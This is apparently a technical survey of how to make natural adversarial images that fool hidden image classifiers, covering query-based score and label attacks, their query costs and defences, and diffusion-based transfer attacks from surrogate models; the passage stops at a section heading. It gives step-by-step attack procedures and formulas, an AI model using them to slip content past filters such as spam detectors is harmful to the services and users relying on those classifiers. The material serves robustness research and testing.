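# Making natural adversarial images for a hidden classifier without surrogate models, trained attack priors or large query budgets

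## Natural adversarial images and the attacker who cannot see the model

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence for each label. A natural adversarial image is a realistic picture that people label correctly and a classifier gets wrong. Suppose someone edits a photograph of an alligator on a riverbank to add morning fog, and the classifier's label changes from "alligator" to "cliff", although people still see an alligator. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers made similar mistakes on unedited photographs, labelling a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

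Researchers call the person who makes a natural adversarial image the attacker, even when the purpose is testing, and they call the classifier the victim model. Making such an image on purpose is hard when the victim model is hidden, because the attacker does not know in advance whether fog, snow, another background or a different colour will mislead it. Most methods compensate by sending the victim model a great many trial images, using a second classifier as a stand-in, or training a model beforehand to produce misleading images. Work from 2024 to 2026 tries to do without these aids.

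Natural adversarial images are useful to both attackers and testers. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) gives two reasons for studying misleading inputs: attackers might exploit them, and they reveal a lack of robustness that may keep a classifier out of some applications. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a spammer who alters an image to get it past a social network's spam detector. For testers, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) raises the concern that a self-driving car's vision system could be confident that nobody is in front of the car when someone is. Testers have a particular reason to prefer natural images, because a deployed camera will eventually encounter fog but will rarely encounter noise optimised by an algorithm. A single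 failure in fog shows that the classifier can fail, but measuring how often it would fail on the road requires a separate test.

### Found photographs and made images

The phrase "natural adversarial example" has two meanings. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for an unmodified photograph that classifiers get wrong. They started from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that most classifiers in this field are trained on, and chose 200 classes in which a mistake would be glaring. They downloaded new photographs of those classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they discarded the photograph. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 survived this filter, and the researchers eventually picked 80 by hand.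 The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, a classifier that was not used in the filtering, labels about 2% of them correctly, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%.

The failures in ImageNet-A also suggest that changing the background may change a classifier's answer, even if the object stays the same. Classifiers had learned to associate snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys.

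The other meaning covers images that somebody has made. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) start with a given picture and look for a similar one that changes the classifier's answer. They train an image generator, which turns a short list of numbers (the latent) into a picture, and a second network that converts a picture back into its latent. The attack draws random latents close to that of the given picture, decodes each into a picture and gets the victim model's label for it. If no label changes, the attack widens the range and draws again. Among the pictures that change the label, it keeps the one whose latent is closest to the original's.

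Zhao and colleagues changed a classifier's answer from "church" to "tower" by generating pictures in which a roof was sharper, a building was narrower or a tree had become a tower. Their formal condition requires only that the classifier's answer differ from its answer on the original. A church with a new tower beside it meets that condition, yet it is hard to call "tower" a mistake. The definition given at the start therefore also requires that people still give the image its original label.

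The term has never had a single meaning. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) had already used "natural adversarial image" for a misclassified photograph that the classifier would get right after an imperceptible change. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) defines natural adversarial examples as realistic images whose true and predicted labels differ, and credits the idea to Hendrycks and colleagues, although it studies generated images. Someone attacking a hidden classifier usually wants a failure on demand and cannot wait for a filter to find one, so work on such attacks uses the phrase for images made for the purpose.

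### Editing a photograph or synthesising a new one

An attacker can make the image by editing or by synthesis. Editing changes an existing photograph, as the fog did, while synthesis produces a new picture of the same class. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) used synthesis in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They trained a generator that takes a class and a latent as input, fixed the class, and searched for a latent whose image the victim misclassified. They compare this to an attacker who, instead of putting stickers on an existing stop sign, manufactures a new one in a different font or size that drivers recognise and the classifier does not.

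A success is easier to verify with an edited image than with a synthesised one. An edited image keeps its original's label, and the tester can first confirm that the victim classified the original correctly, so a later mistake comes from the edit. A synthesised image has no original, so its label is the class the attacker requested, but the generator sometimes produces something else. Song, Kushman and colleagues therefore showed each picture to five paid annotators and took the majority vote as the true label. Synthesis is also of little use to an attacker who must get one specific photograph past a filter, because it produces a different image of the same class.

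*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) excludes synthesis from its definition because two of the conditions need a reference image. The victim must classify the original correctly, people must give the altered image the same label as the original, and the victim must misclassify the altered image. People also rate how modified each image looks, and the average rating for altered images may differ from the average for originals by no more than a set tolerance, which was 0.2 in the experiments. This is stricter than requiring images to look plausible, and it is disputed whether published attacks meet even that weaker requirement.

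### Norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks

Most research on adversarial images has avoided questions of appearance by keeping the change small. A norm-bounded attack may change an image $x$ into $x'$ only if

$$\|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a fixed number and $p$ determines how to measure the change. Serban and colleagues explain the usual choices. With $p = 0$ the measure counts the pixels that differ. With $p = 2$ it is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images, and with $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel value. When $\epsilon$ is small enough, nobody needs to ask what the new picture shows, because it looks the same as the old one.

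Fog exceeds any such bound because it visibly changes almost every pixel. An unrestricted attack may change the image by any amount, provided the result looks natural and keeps its label. Some unrestricted attacks limit how far they move the latent, but Fazlija and colleagues still count them as unrestricted because these attacks don't limit the pixel changes.

A defence against norm-bounded attacks may do nothing against an attacker who generates new images. Song, Kushman and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that no norm-bounded attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ could succeed on more than 5.8% of images. They generated digits that this classifier got wrong, and annotators agreed that 88.8% of those digits belonged to the intended class. The guarantee still held, they point out, because it did not cover such images.

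Without a bound on how much an attacker may change an image, people have to judge what the image shows. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which classifiers had to tell birds from bicycles, and an image counted against a classifier only when every human judge agreed on what it showed. Attackers could use any method, including guess-and-check, which means trying images that the classifier seems likely to get wrong. Guess-and-check is also the natural starting point for an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier.

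### How much the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the victim model's design and weights and can compute its gradients. A gradient shows how the model's confidence would respond to a small change in every pixel at once, so the attacker can use it to alter the image until the model misclassifies it. Song, Kushman and colleagues assumed this access when they searched for their digits.

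When the victim model is hidden, the attacker can learn about it only through queries. A query is one image submitted to the model and the answer it returns. Under score-based access, the answer includes the model's confidence for each class. Under decision-based access, it is only the predicted label or whether the label changed. In the most restrictive case, the attacker cannot make any queries before sending the final image.

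Real services fall at different points along this range. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on hidden classifiers, mentions face-recognition tools that return only match or mismatch, and malware authors who never get to try the victim's scanner. Many commercial services return confidences for only the few most likely labels, while most score-based attacks assume the attacker sees confidences for every label. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for the shorter list, although they consider that setting the most likely in practice.

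Score-based attackers commonly turn the list into one number, the margin score. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, use it to guide a search over edits. For an edited image $x'$ with true class $y$, the score is

$$J(x') = \max_{c \neq y} F_c(x') - F_y(x'),$$

where $F_c(x')$ is the victim's confidence in class $c$. In words, it is the highest confidence in any wrong class minus the confidence in the true class. A score above zero means that the victim gets the image wrong. Here are invented figures for the alligator and a victim with three classes:

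| Image | Alligator | Cliff | Lynx | Margin score | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.50 | alligator |
| Fog added | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | −0.06 | alligator |
| Fog and evening light | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 | +0.14 | cliff |

An attacker with score-based access can see from the second row that fog nearly succeeded and is worth trying again with something added. If the attacker has only decision-based access, both rows return "alligator", so the attacker cannot tell an edit that almost worked from one that didn't help.

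While the victim classifies the image correctly, its top two confidences belong to the true class and the strongest wrong class, so a service that returns only those two gives the attacker enough to compute the margin score. Once the victim misclassifies the image, the label alone shows that the attack has succeeded.

### Three exclusions

Song, Go and Jung aim to produce natural adversarial images without a surrogate model, a trained attack prior or a large number of queries. In their method, the Adversarial Scenario Attack, a language model proposes edits in plain sentences and an image editor carries them out. The method uses the victim classifier's margin score to choose which edits to pursue.

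A surrogate model is a classifier that the attacker can fully inspect and uses in place of the victim, hoping that an image that fools the surrogate will also fool the victim. This report covers only attacks that don't use a surrogate.

An attack prior is knowledge of where adversarial images lie, which the attacker acquires in advance by training a model for that purpose. DifAttack, one of the methods that Song, Go and Jung compare with their own, trains a network on pairs of clean and adversarial images before the attack. The second exclusion rules out this kind of training. The generator of Zhao and colleagues is a borderline case because they trained it for the attack, but it learned only what ordinary pictures look like.

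The third exclusion is large query budgets. The attacker must still query the victim, since nothing else reveals how it behaves. Song, Go and Jung allow at most 100 queries per image. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses 360 or 720, and Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 candidate pictures each time they widened their search.

The exclusions still allow general-purpose generators and language models. The Adversarial Scenario Attack relies on FLUX.2 [klein] 9B-KV, an image editor from Black Forest Labs, and Gemma 4 E4B, a language model that also accepts images. Song, Go and Jung adapted neither to the task, but both had already been trained on very large amounts of data. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker who downloads a ready-made surrogate implicitly benefits from the data used to train it, and the same reasoning applies to an editor.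 For example, the editor can already generate a good approximation of an alligator in fog. The language model's training text probably includes research on how classifiers depend on backgrounds, which would amount to a weak prior that nobody trained for the attack. The exclusions therefore describe what the attacker has to prepare, and an attack with "no attack prior" can still use prior knowledge. They still matter in practice because the attacker can start on a new victim at once.

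### The ImageNet-compatible set

Most of the studies test their attacks on the same 1,000 pictures, known as the ImageNet-compatible set, which comes from the competition that Kurakin and colleagues ran at the 2017 NIPS conference. The organisers wanted entrants to be able to reuse existing ImageNet classifiers on pictures that no public dataset contained, so they collected new images, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Entrants received 1,000 of these images for development, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring. Song, Go and Jung use a version that covers 430 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and they reduce its images from 299 by 299 pixels to 224 by 224.

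Kurakin and colleagues built this set in nearly the opposite way to ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded every image a classifier got right, whereas Kurakin and colleagues started from a classifier's predictions and confirmed them, which presumably favours images that are easy for classifiers. That suits an attack study, because the model should classify the original correctly and the edited version wrongly. Modern models still misclassify some of the originals, however, and researchers have to decide whether to count those. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest whose organisers avoided this problem by taking 15 validation images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and accepting only images that the target models classified correctly.

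## Why searching by queries is expensive

Without the victim's gradient, an attacker has to find out by trial and error how to change each pixel, and the number of queries grows with the size of the image. The attacks in this section all change pixel values directly, and nearly all come from research on norm-bounded attacks.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

The most obvious approach is to change one pixel value slightly, submit the image, note how the score moved, and go on to the next value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a single gradient estimate would take more than 150,000 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, put the cost of earlier targeted attacks, including those that worked coordinate by coordinate, at around millions of queries. (A targeted attack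 must produce one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack, which is what this report is mostly about, may produce any wrong label.)

Ilyas and colleagues reduced the cost by changing all the values at once, using a method called NES (natural evolution strategies). Let $S(x)$ be the score that the attacker wants to raise, for instance the margin score. The attacker draws a pattern $u$ of random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each pixel value, and submits two images, one with a faint copy of the pattern added to $x$ and one with the same copy subtracted. Suppose the margin score is −0.498 with the pattern added and −0.502 with it subtracted. The pattern helps a little, so it enters the estimate with a small positive weight. Had the two scores been the other way round, the weight would have been negative. After $q$ patterns the estimate is

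$$\hat g_{\text{NES}} = \frac{1}{2q\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big[S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x-\eta u_k)\big]\,u_k,$$

where $\eta$ sets how faint the copies are. The attacker then moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, according to the sign of the estimate, and trims any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original. After that the procedure starts again from the new image with new patterns. An attacker with 10,000 queries who spends 100 on each estimate can take 100 steps.

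ZOsignSGD takes the same kind of signed step but saves queries by measuring each pattern on one side only. In the notation of *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, its estimate is

$$\hat g_{\text{ZO}} = \frac{1}{q\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big[S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x)\big]\,u_k.$$

All the differences share the term $S(x)$, so $q$ patterns need $q+1$ queries, while NES needs $2q$. With 100 queries, ZOsignSGD can test 99 patterns and NES only 50, but each of ZOsignSGD's measurements is less accurate. If the score curves near $x$, the curvature changes $S(x+\eta u)$ and $S(x-\eta u)$ by the same amount, so it cancels when NES subtracts one from the other. It remains as an error in ZOsignSGD's one-sided difference.

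### Keeping whatever helps

Random search does without a gradient estimate. The attacker proposes a change, submits the result, and keeps the change if the score went up.

SimBA takes its proposals from a fixed set of orthogonal directions, each of which changes a single pixel value in the simplest version. It tries a small step along each direction and, if that doesn't help, a step the opposite way, so each direction takes at most two queries. Square Attack proposes larger changes. It picks a square window at random and shifts each colour channel inside it by the full $\epsilon$, up or down. This presumably works well because classifiers respond more to a coherent patch than to the same amount of change scattered over unrelated pixels.

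According to Suya and colleagues, gradient estimation does better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change, while random search tends to do better when the attacker may make any change within a fixed bound. Random search also works on classifiers that have no gradient to estimate.

### What the number of pixels costs

How good is an estimate built from $q$ patterns? Suppose that the scores are exact and that the score is close to linear around $x$. Each measurement then reveals exactly how much of the true gradient $g$ lies along the direction tried. Take $q$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_q$ of length 1, all at right angles to one another. (Independent random patterns in 150,528 dimensions are very nearly at right angles anyway.) The best available estimate is the part of $g$ that lies in those directions:

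$$\hat g = \sum_{k=1}^{q}(g\cdot u_k)\,u_k.$$

The cosine of the angle between $\hat g$ and $g$ measures how well they agree, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Since $g\cdot\hat g=\sum_k (g\cdot u_k)^2=\|\hat g\|^2$,

$$\cos\theta=\frac{g\cdot\hat g}{\|g\|\,\|\hat g\|}=\frac{\|\hat g\|}{\|g\|},\qquad \cos^2\theta=\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{(g\cdot u_k)^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

If the attacker tried all $d$ directions, the last sum would equal 1. Random directions favour no part of the gradient, so each contributes $1/d$ on average and $q$ of them contribute $q/d$. The cosine is therefore about $\sqrt{q/d}$. For a 224 by 224 colour image:

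| Directions tried | Queries, in pairs | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.26 |
| 37,632 | 75,264 | 0.50 |

With 100 directions, the estimate is 88.5 degrees from the true gradient, only slightly better than a random guess. To double the cosine of that angle, the attacker needs four times as many directions.

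For a short step of fixed length, the gain in score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the step and the true gradient. A step along the 100-direction estimate gains about 2.6% as much as an equal step along the true gradient, so the attacker needs about 39 such steps, or 7,800 queries, to match one step by a white-box attacker. Those steps also change the image more, because nearly all of each step goes in useless directions, which differ from step to step and so don't cancel. If the gradient stays the same throughout, the image ends up about six times as far from the original as the white-box attacker's image, for the same gain in score. The signed steps that NES and ZOsignSGD take make about the same fraction of the possible progress if the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed.

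SimBA has the same limit. If its directions are random and the gradient stays constant, the total change after $q$ accepted moves has a cosine of about $0.8\sqrt{q/d}$ with the gradient. Square Attack can exceed this cosine only to the extent that square patches suit the classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues give a guarantee for NES in which the number of samples doesn't depend on the number of pixels. But the guarantee is about the gradient's length, and an attacker can estimate that accurately while knowing little about the gradient's direction.

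Pixel search is not as bad as the formula suggests, because extra pixels make the direction harder to find but also shorten the distance an image has to move before its label changes. A classifier adds up the effects of all 150,528 values, so a tiny change to each can shift the score a great deal, and 2.6% of a steep gradient may be enough. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 attacks on hidden classifiers, found that attacks succeeded less often on smaller images and attributes this to the greater distance those images have to move.

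An attacker can also raise the ratio $q/d$, for example by applying the same estimators to an image generator's latent, or replace random directions with better ones from a surrogate model. Song, Go and Jung's limit of 100 queries per image would allow a pixel search without such help only one NES step, with a cosine of 0.018.

### When the victim returns only a label

Under decision-based access, the victim's output is informative only near the decision boundary, the surface between images the victim classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. Decision-based attacks therefore start with an image on the wrong side, such as a photograph of another class, and move towards the original.

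Boundary Attack does this by a random walk that starts from a misclassified image. It takes a small random step sideways, then a small step towards the original photograph. If the victim still gives a wrong label, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise, it discards the new image and tries again. The attacker uses the queries to make the misclassified image look like the original.

HopSkipJump chooses its steps more carefully:

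1. It blends the current image with the original and repeatedly halves the interval in which the label changes. Ten queries narrow the location of the boundary to about a thousandth of the initial distance.
2. Around that point it submits copies with random patterns added. Some patterns leave the image misclassified and others restore the correct label. The attack adds up the former and subtracts the latter, which gives an estimate of the direction that leads away from the correct class.
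3. It moves in that direction and returns to the first step.

The estimate resembles the one in NES, except that each query returns a yes or no instead of a number. The dimension argument still applies, and each query gives less information.

Wang and Cullina, in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, measured how much closer two attacks get to the original image with more queries. After 1,000 queries per image, the average Euclidean distance from the original was 79.6 for Boundary Attack and 71.4 for HopSkipJump. After 20,000, it was 40.9 and 10.9. In the sample pictures, which cover only four photographs, Boundary Attack leaves visible grain at 1,000 queries that is largely gone at 20,000. But the distances suggest that Boundary Attack could still have come much closer to the original, since twenty times as many queries only halved its distance, while HopSkipJump's fell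 by about 85%.

### How many queries attacks have needed

Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, under three kinds of access. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.05.

| What the victim returned | Images attacked | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence for every class | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its confidence | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
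| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row is so much higher because Ilyas and colleagues had to estimate the score that the classifier didn't return. They submitted many copies of an image with random noise added and measured how often the classifier still returned the target label. Each estimate of the score therefore took a batch of queries, and they needed many such estimates to estimate the gradient once.

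These figures are from 2018, and an attacker who will accept any wrong label needs fewer queries. More recently, Zheng and colleagues used a common framework to test 29 query-based attacks published from 2017 to 2023. They found steady progress, and almost all the score-based methods eventually reached a high success rate in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, but the query budgets remained large. For untargeted decision-based attacks, they allowed each image up to 10,000 queries before counting it as a failure, and some images used them all. In targeted attacks on defended classifiers, score-based methods needed from a few thousand to 30,000 or 40,000 queries.

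The most efficient methods in both categories, MCG for scores and CISA for labels, use information from a surrogate model. Their advantage would be expected from the dimension argument, since surrogates supply directions that are better than random. Among score-based methods without a surrogate, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each gradient entry, flipping blocks of signs to see whether the score improves.

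Averages from such comparisons understate the number of queries needed, because Zheng and colleagues average over successful attacks only. An attack that fails on the hardest images can therefore appear to need fewer queries than one that keeps querying until it succeeds on them. The same images are often hard for every method, and they tend to lie far from the decision boundary. The newer classifiers ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 generally required more queries per unit of success than ResNet-50, so results on older models may make an attack look more efficient than it would be on newer ones.

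A query count also means little without the limit on how much each pixel can change. When Zheng and colleagues set that limit at 1/255, the best score-based attack succeeded on 31% of images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and every other method on 100%.

### Price, rate limits and monitoring

Ilyas and colleagues cite Clarifai, a company that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries to its image filter after the first 2,500. At that rate, ignoring the free allowance, attacking a single image would cost about $28 with 11,550 queries, about $6,500 with 2.7 million, and 24 cents with 100. Attacking 1,000 photographs at 11,550 queries each would cost nearly $28,000.

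Rate limits slow the search. If a service accepted one query per second, 11,550 queries would take a little over three hours and 2.7 million would take a month. Suya and colleagues add that attackers may want to avoid raising suspicion. Methods exist to monitor for runs of near-identical queries, which all the attacks described here produce.

The operator can also make each query less useful. Zheng and colleagues tested a defence called RND, which adds random noise to incoming images, and found that it mainly raised the number of queries an attack needed. NES depends on tiny differences between two scores, which a little noise is enough to hide. Another defence, AAA, adjusts the returned scores to lead score-based attacks in the wrong direction, and it markedly reduced their success.

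Some attackers face none of these limits. Suya and colleagues mention a model that runs in a secure enclave on the attacker's own hardware. The enclave hides the weights, but the attacker can query the model as often as they like. A company testing its own classifier pays only for computing time, though it would normally have access to the gradient and not need to estimate it.

### Small changes that no camera would record

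Even with unlimited queries, these attacks would not produce natural adversarial images. The search favours small changes that raise the score, whether or not light, weather or a lens could cause them. The result is usually faint grain over the whole picture, or coloured squares in the case of Square Attack.

Wang and Cullina's measurements show that an image can be close to its original and still be unnatural. They used LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person, and FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which measures how far a set of images departs statistically from a reference set. Lower is closer for both. They compared the two pixel attacks with their own method, which edits the photograph using an image generator:

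| Attack | Queries | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 20,000 | 0.052 | 126.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 5,000 | 0.043 | 115.0 |
| Wang and Cullina's editor | about 1,000 | 0.144 | 68.2 |

The pixel attacks changed each photograph less, but as a set their images were much further from ordinary photographs. Part of that gap may come from the measure itself, because FID compares images using a neural network's internal features, which adversarial noise can disturb without a person noticing. The grain that Wang and Cullina show at lower budgets suggests that the gap is also partly real.

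The more serious problem for a tester is that the search never tries an image of the alligator in fog. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump use extra queries to bring the image closer to the original photograph, so the alligator picture gets cleaner as the budget grows.

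## Attacks that transfer from a surrogate model

An attacker with a surrogate model can compute the surrogate's gradient exactly instead of estimating the victim's gradient from queries. The attacker uses this gradient to make an image that fools the surrogate, then sends only that image to the victim. If the image also fools the victim, it has transferred, and the attack has succeeded with a single query.

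### Why an image fools a second classifier, and why it often doesn't

As in pixel search, the gain from a short step depends on the cosine of the angle between the step and the victim's gradient, so the surrogate's gradient is useful even if it agrees only weakly with the victim's. For a 224 by 224 image, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 is as good as an estimate from about 1,500 random directions, which would take 3,000 queries at every step.

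Weak agreement between the gradients may still not be enough to fool the victim. Suppose the image is equally far from both models' decision boundaries and the scores are close to linear. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.1, the image has to move ten times as far along the surrogate's gradient to cross the victim's boundary as to cross the surrogate's. A norm-bounded attack may reach its limit before then.

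In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) used PGD, a standard white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed bound, to make images against ResNet-50. They then tested them on eight other classifiers. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of the images, while the others misclassified 7.3% on average, only slightly more than their 5.7% on unaltered photographs. ViT-H, a large vision transformer, did no worse on the attacked images than on the originals. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters, while a transformer splits the picture into patches and relates them to one another. Collins and colleagues suggest that the small regions of misleading images around a photograph need not be the same for different classifiers, especially when the architectures differ this much.

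Attacks based on visible cues transfer better. If most photographs of sharks show the sea, separate classifiers will learn to use the sea as evidence for "shark", even when trained on different datasets. A shark lying on sand may then fool all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues selected photographs using ResNet-50, and those photographs fooled DenseNet-121 almost every time. Generative transfer attacks try to cause this kind of mistake.

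### Attacks that edit a given photograph

Natural Color Fool changes only colours. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, describe the following procedure:

1. A segmentation model divides the photograph into regions such as car and mountain.
2. The attack draws a realistic colour distribution for each region from a library, which covers 150 kinds of region with 20 distributions each. It combines them in proportion to the regions' areas.
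3. It recolours the photograph to match, using $x' = T(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H$. Here $x$ is a pixel's colour as three numbers, $\mu_x$ is the photograph's average colour, $\mu_H$ is the average of the new distribution, and $T$ is a 3 by 3 matrix.
4. It repeats this for 50 random choices of colours and keeps the version with the highest margin score on the surrogate.
5. It uses the surrogate's gradient to adjust the nine entries of $T$, each by at most 0.2, over 15 steps.
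6. It runs the colour selection and the adjustment ten times and keeps the best result.

The surrogate therefore scores 500 recolourings of each photograph before the attack submits any to the victim. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the attack raised the error rate of five other convolutional networks by 51 percentage points on average, and that of three transformers by 36. Architecture doesn't fully explain this difference, because the increase for Inception-v3, a convolutional network, was only 29 points.

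The gradient contributes less than one might expect. Yuan and colleagues also ran a version that picks the best of 50 recolourings and stops there. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this version fooled ResNet-50 on 33.0% of images, compared with 47.7% for the full attack. It fooled Inception-v3 itself on 51.6%. An attacker with score-based access to Inception-v3 could have obtained that last result without a surrogate, by sending it the 50 recolourings as queries. (Inception-v3 already misclassified 19.2% of the originals.)

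The other editing attacks use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, a neural network predicts the noise, usually guided by a text prompt. An attacker can also run the steps backwards from a photograph to find a noisy latent from which the model will approximately regenerate the photograph, a process called inversion.

DiffAttack inverts the photograph through the last few diffusion steps, then optimises the resulting latent towards a misclassified picture, using the surrogate's gradient passed back through the generator. Other terms in the loss keep the content close to the original and disrupt the generator's attention, the mechanism that connects words in the prompt with parts of the picture. ACA also optimises a latent of the photograph but allows larger changes to its content. It relies on the generator to keep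 the result natural-looking, or "on the image manifold". APA, presented at NeurIPS 2025, combines the surrogate's gradients from several diffusion steps.

### Attacks that synthesise a new picture

NatADiff, presented at ICLR 2026, starts from random noise and has no original photograph. The attacker chooses a true class $y$, say burger, and a wrong class $\tilde y$, say banana. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose generator, then produces the picture in 200 steps. At each step, the attack replaces the generator's noise prediction with

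$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y+\mu\,\rho\,v_{y\cap\tilde y}-s\,\beta_t\,g .$$

The first term, $\epsilon(z_t)$, is the noise predicted for the current latent $z_t$ without a prompt. The vector $v_y$ is the change that the prompt "burger" makes to this prediction, and $v_{y\cap\tilde y}$ is the change that "banana and burger" makes. The numbers $\omega$ and $\rho$ set how strongly each prompt acts, and $\mu$ divides the influence between them. Collins and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.2, so the picture is mostly a burger with some influence from the combined prompt.

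The attack uses the surrogate only to compute $g$. It estimates the finished picture from the current latent, makes several transformed copies, and averages the surrogate's outputs over them. It then takes the gradient of the log-probability of "banana" with respect to the latent and scales it to length 1. $s$ sets the strength of $g$, and $\beta_t$ is the noise level at that step. Since the generator removes the predicted noise, subtracting $g$ from the prediction moves the picture towards "banana".

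The attack uses transformed copies because faint patterns that fool a classifier often stop working when the picture is cropped or shifted. Averaging over the copies weakens the gradient towards such patterns and leaves more of it towards visible features of a banana. The attack also repeats some steps, adding noise back and removing it again, so that the generator can repair damage to the picture. If the surrogate still doesn't classify the final picture as a banana, the attack runs again with larger $\mu$ and $s$. One picture takes about 103 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

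Collins and colleagues chose the wrong class either at random or as the one whose name is closest in meaning to the true one. They counted any wrong answer as a success. The table gives their success rates, in percent, for images made against ResNet-50. The last column is the average over eight other classifiers, including the three shown. "Plain guidance" is AdvDiff, an earlier method that uses the surrogate's gradient but no combined prompt.

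| Attack | Starting point | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | ViT-H | Eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | photograph | 74.8 | 37.3 | 33.4 | 17.2 | 30.0 |
| DiffAttack | photograph | 92.5 | 52.5 | 47.1 | 28.4 | 41.6 |
| ACA | photograph | 78.8 | 52.7 | 53.3 | 41.8 | 49.6 |
| Plain guidance, similar class | noise | 99.9 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 29.7 | 38.9 |
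| NatADiff, random class | noise | 96.9 | 56.5 | 60.1 | 36.8 | 51.8 |
| NatADiff, similar class | noise | 99.3 | 72.1 | 68.3 | 45.3 | 64.3 |

NatADiff transfers best in these tests, but the comparison favours attacks that start from noise. ACA edits photographs, and the eight classifiers misclassify only 5.7% of them unaltered, so nearly all of its successes come from the edits. Synthesised images may have a much higher error rate even before an attack. With random wrong classes, plain guidance fooled classifiers other than the surrogate 26% to 40% of the time, and the choice of surrogate made little difference. Images made against Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-50 35.1% of the time, and those made against ViT-H did so 33.9% of the time. Since plain guidance hardly changes what the generator would have produced, the classifiers probably misclassify about a third of the generator's images without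 any attack. NatADiff's 25-point lead over plain guidance is therefore better evidence for the method than its lead over ACA.

ScoreAdv uses a simpler update. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, let an existing diffusion model take an ordinary denoising step towards the true class, which gives a slightly cleaner picture $\bar x_{t-1}$, and then add

$$\sigma_t^2\,s_a\,\nabla_{\bar x_{t-1}}\log p_f(\tilde y\mid\bar x_{t-1}),$$

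where $p_f$ is the surrogate's confidence, $s_a$ is the strength of the push and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of random noise at that step. After 1,000 steps, the attack adds noise to the finished picture, nudges it along the surrogate's gradient and starts again, for three rounds in all. The attacker may supply a reference photograph. In that case, the attack finds the areas the surrogate relies on to recognise the class and blends those areas of the photograph into the picture at every step. The result then resembles a particular photograph, although the process still begins with noise.

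With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv succeeded 51.2% of the time on average across nine other classifiers, compared with 49.7% for AdvDiff, the next best attack. With ViT-B, a vision transformer, as the surrogate, the rates were 57.3% and 50.3%. Huang and Tang define success as producing the chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. They may not have applied that rule to every transfer result, because their comparison includes Natural Color Fool, whose published version doesn't target a particular class.

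The two studies report very different transfer rates for NatADiff. Huang and Tang report that images made against ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 only 18.7% of the time, whereas Collins and colleagues report 60.1% with random wrong classes and 68.3% with similar ones. A stricter success rule would explain part of the gap if the lower figure counts only images classified as the chosen label. Until someone runs both attacks with the same success rule and settings, we can't tell from the published numbers which attack transfers better.

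### Features of the wrong class

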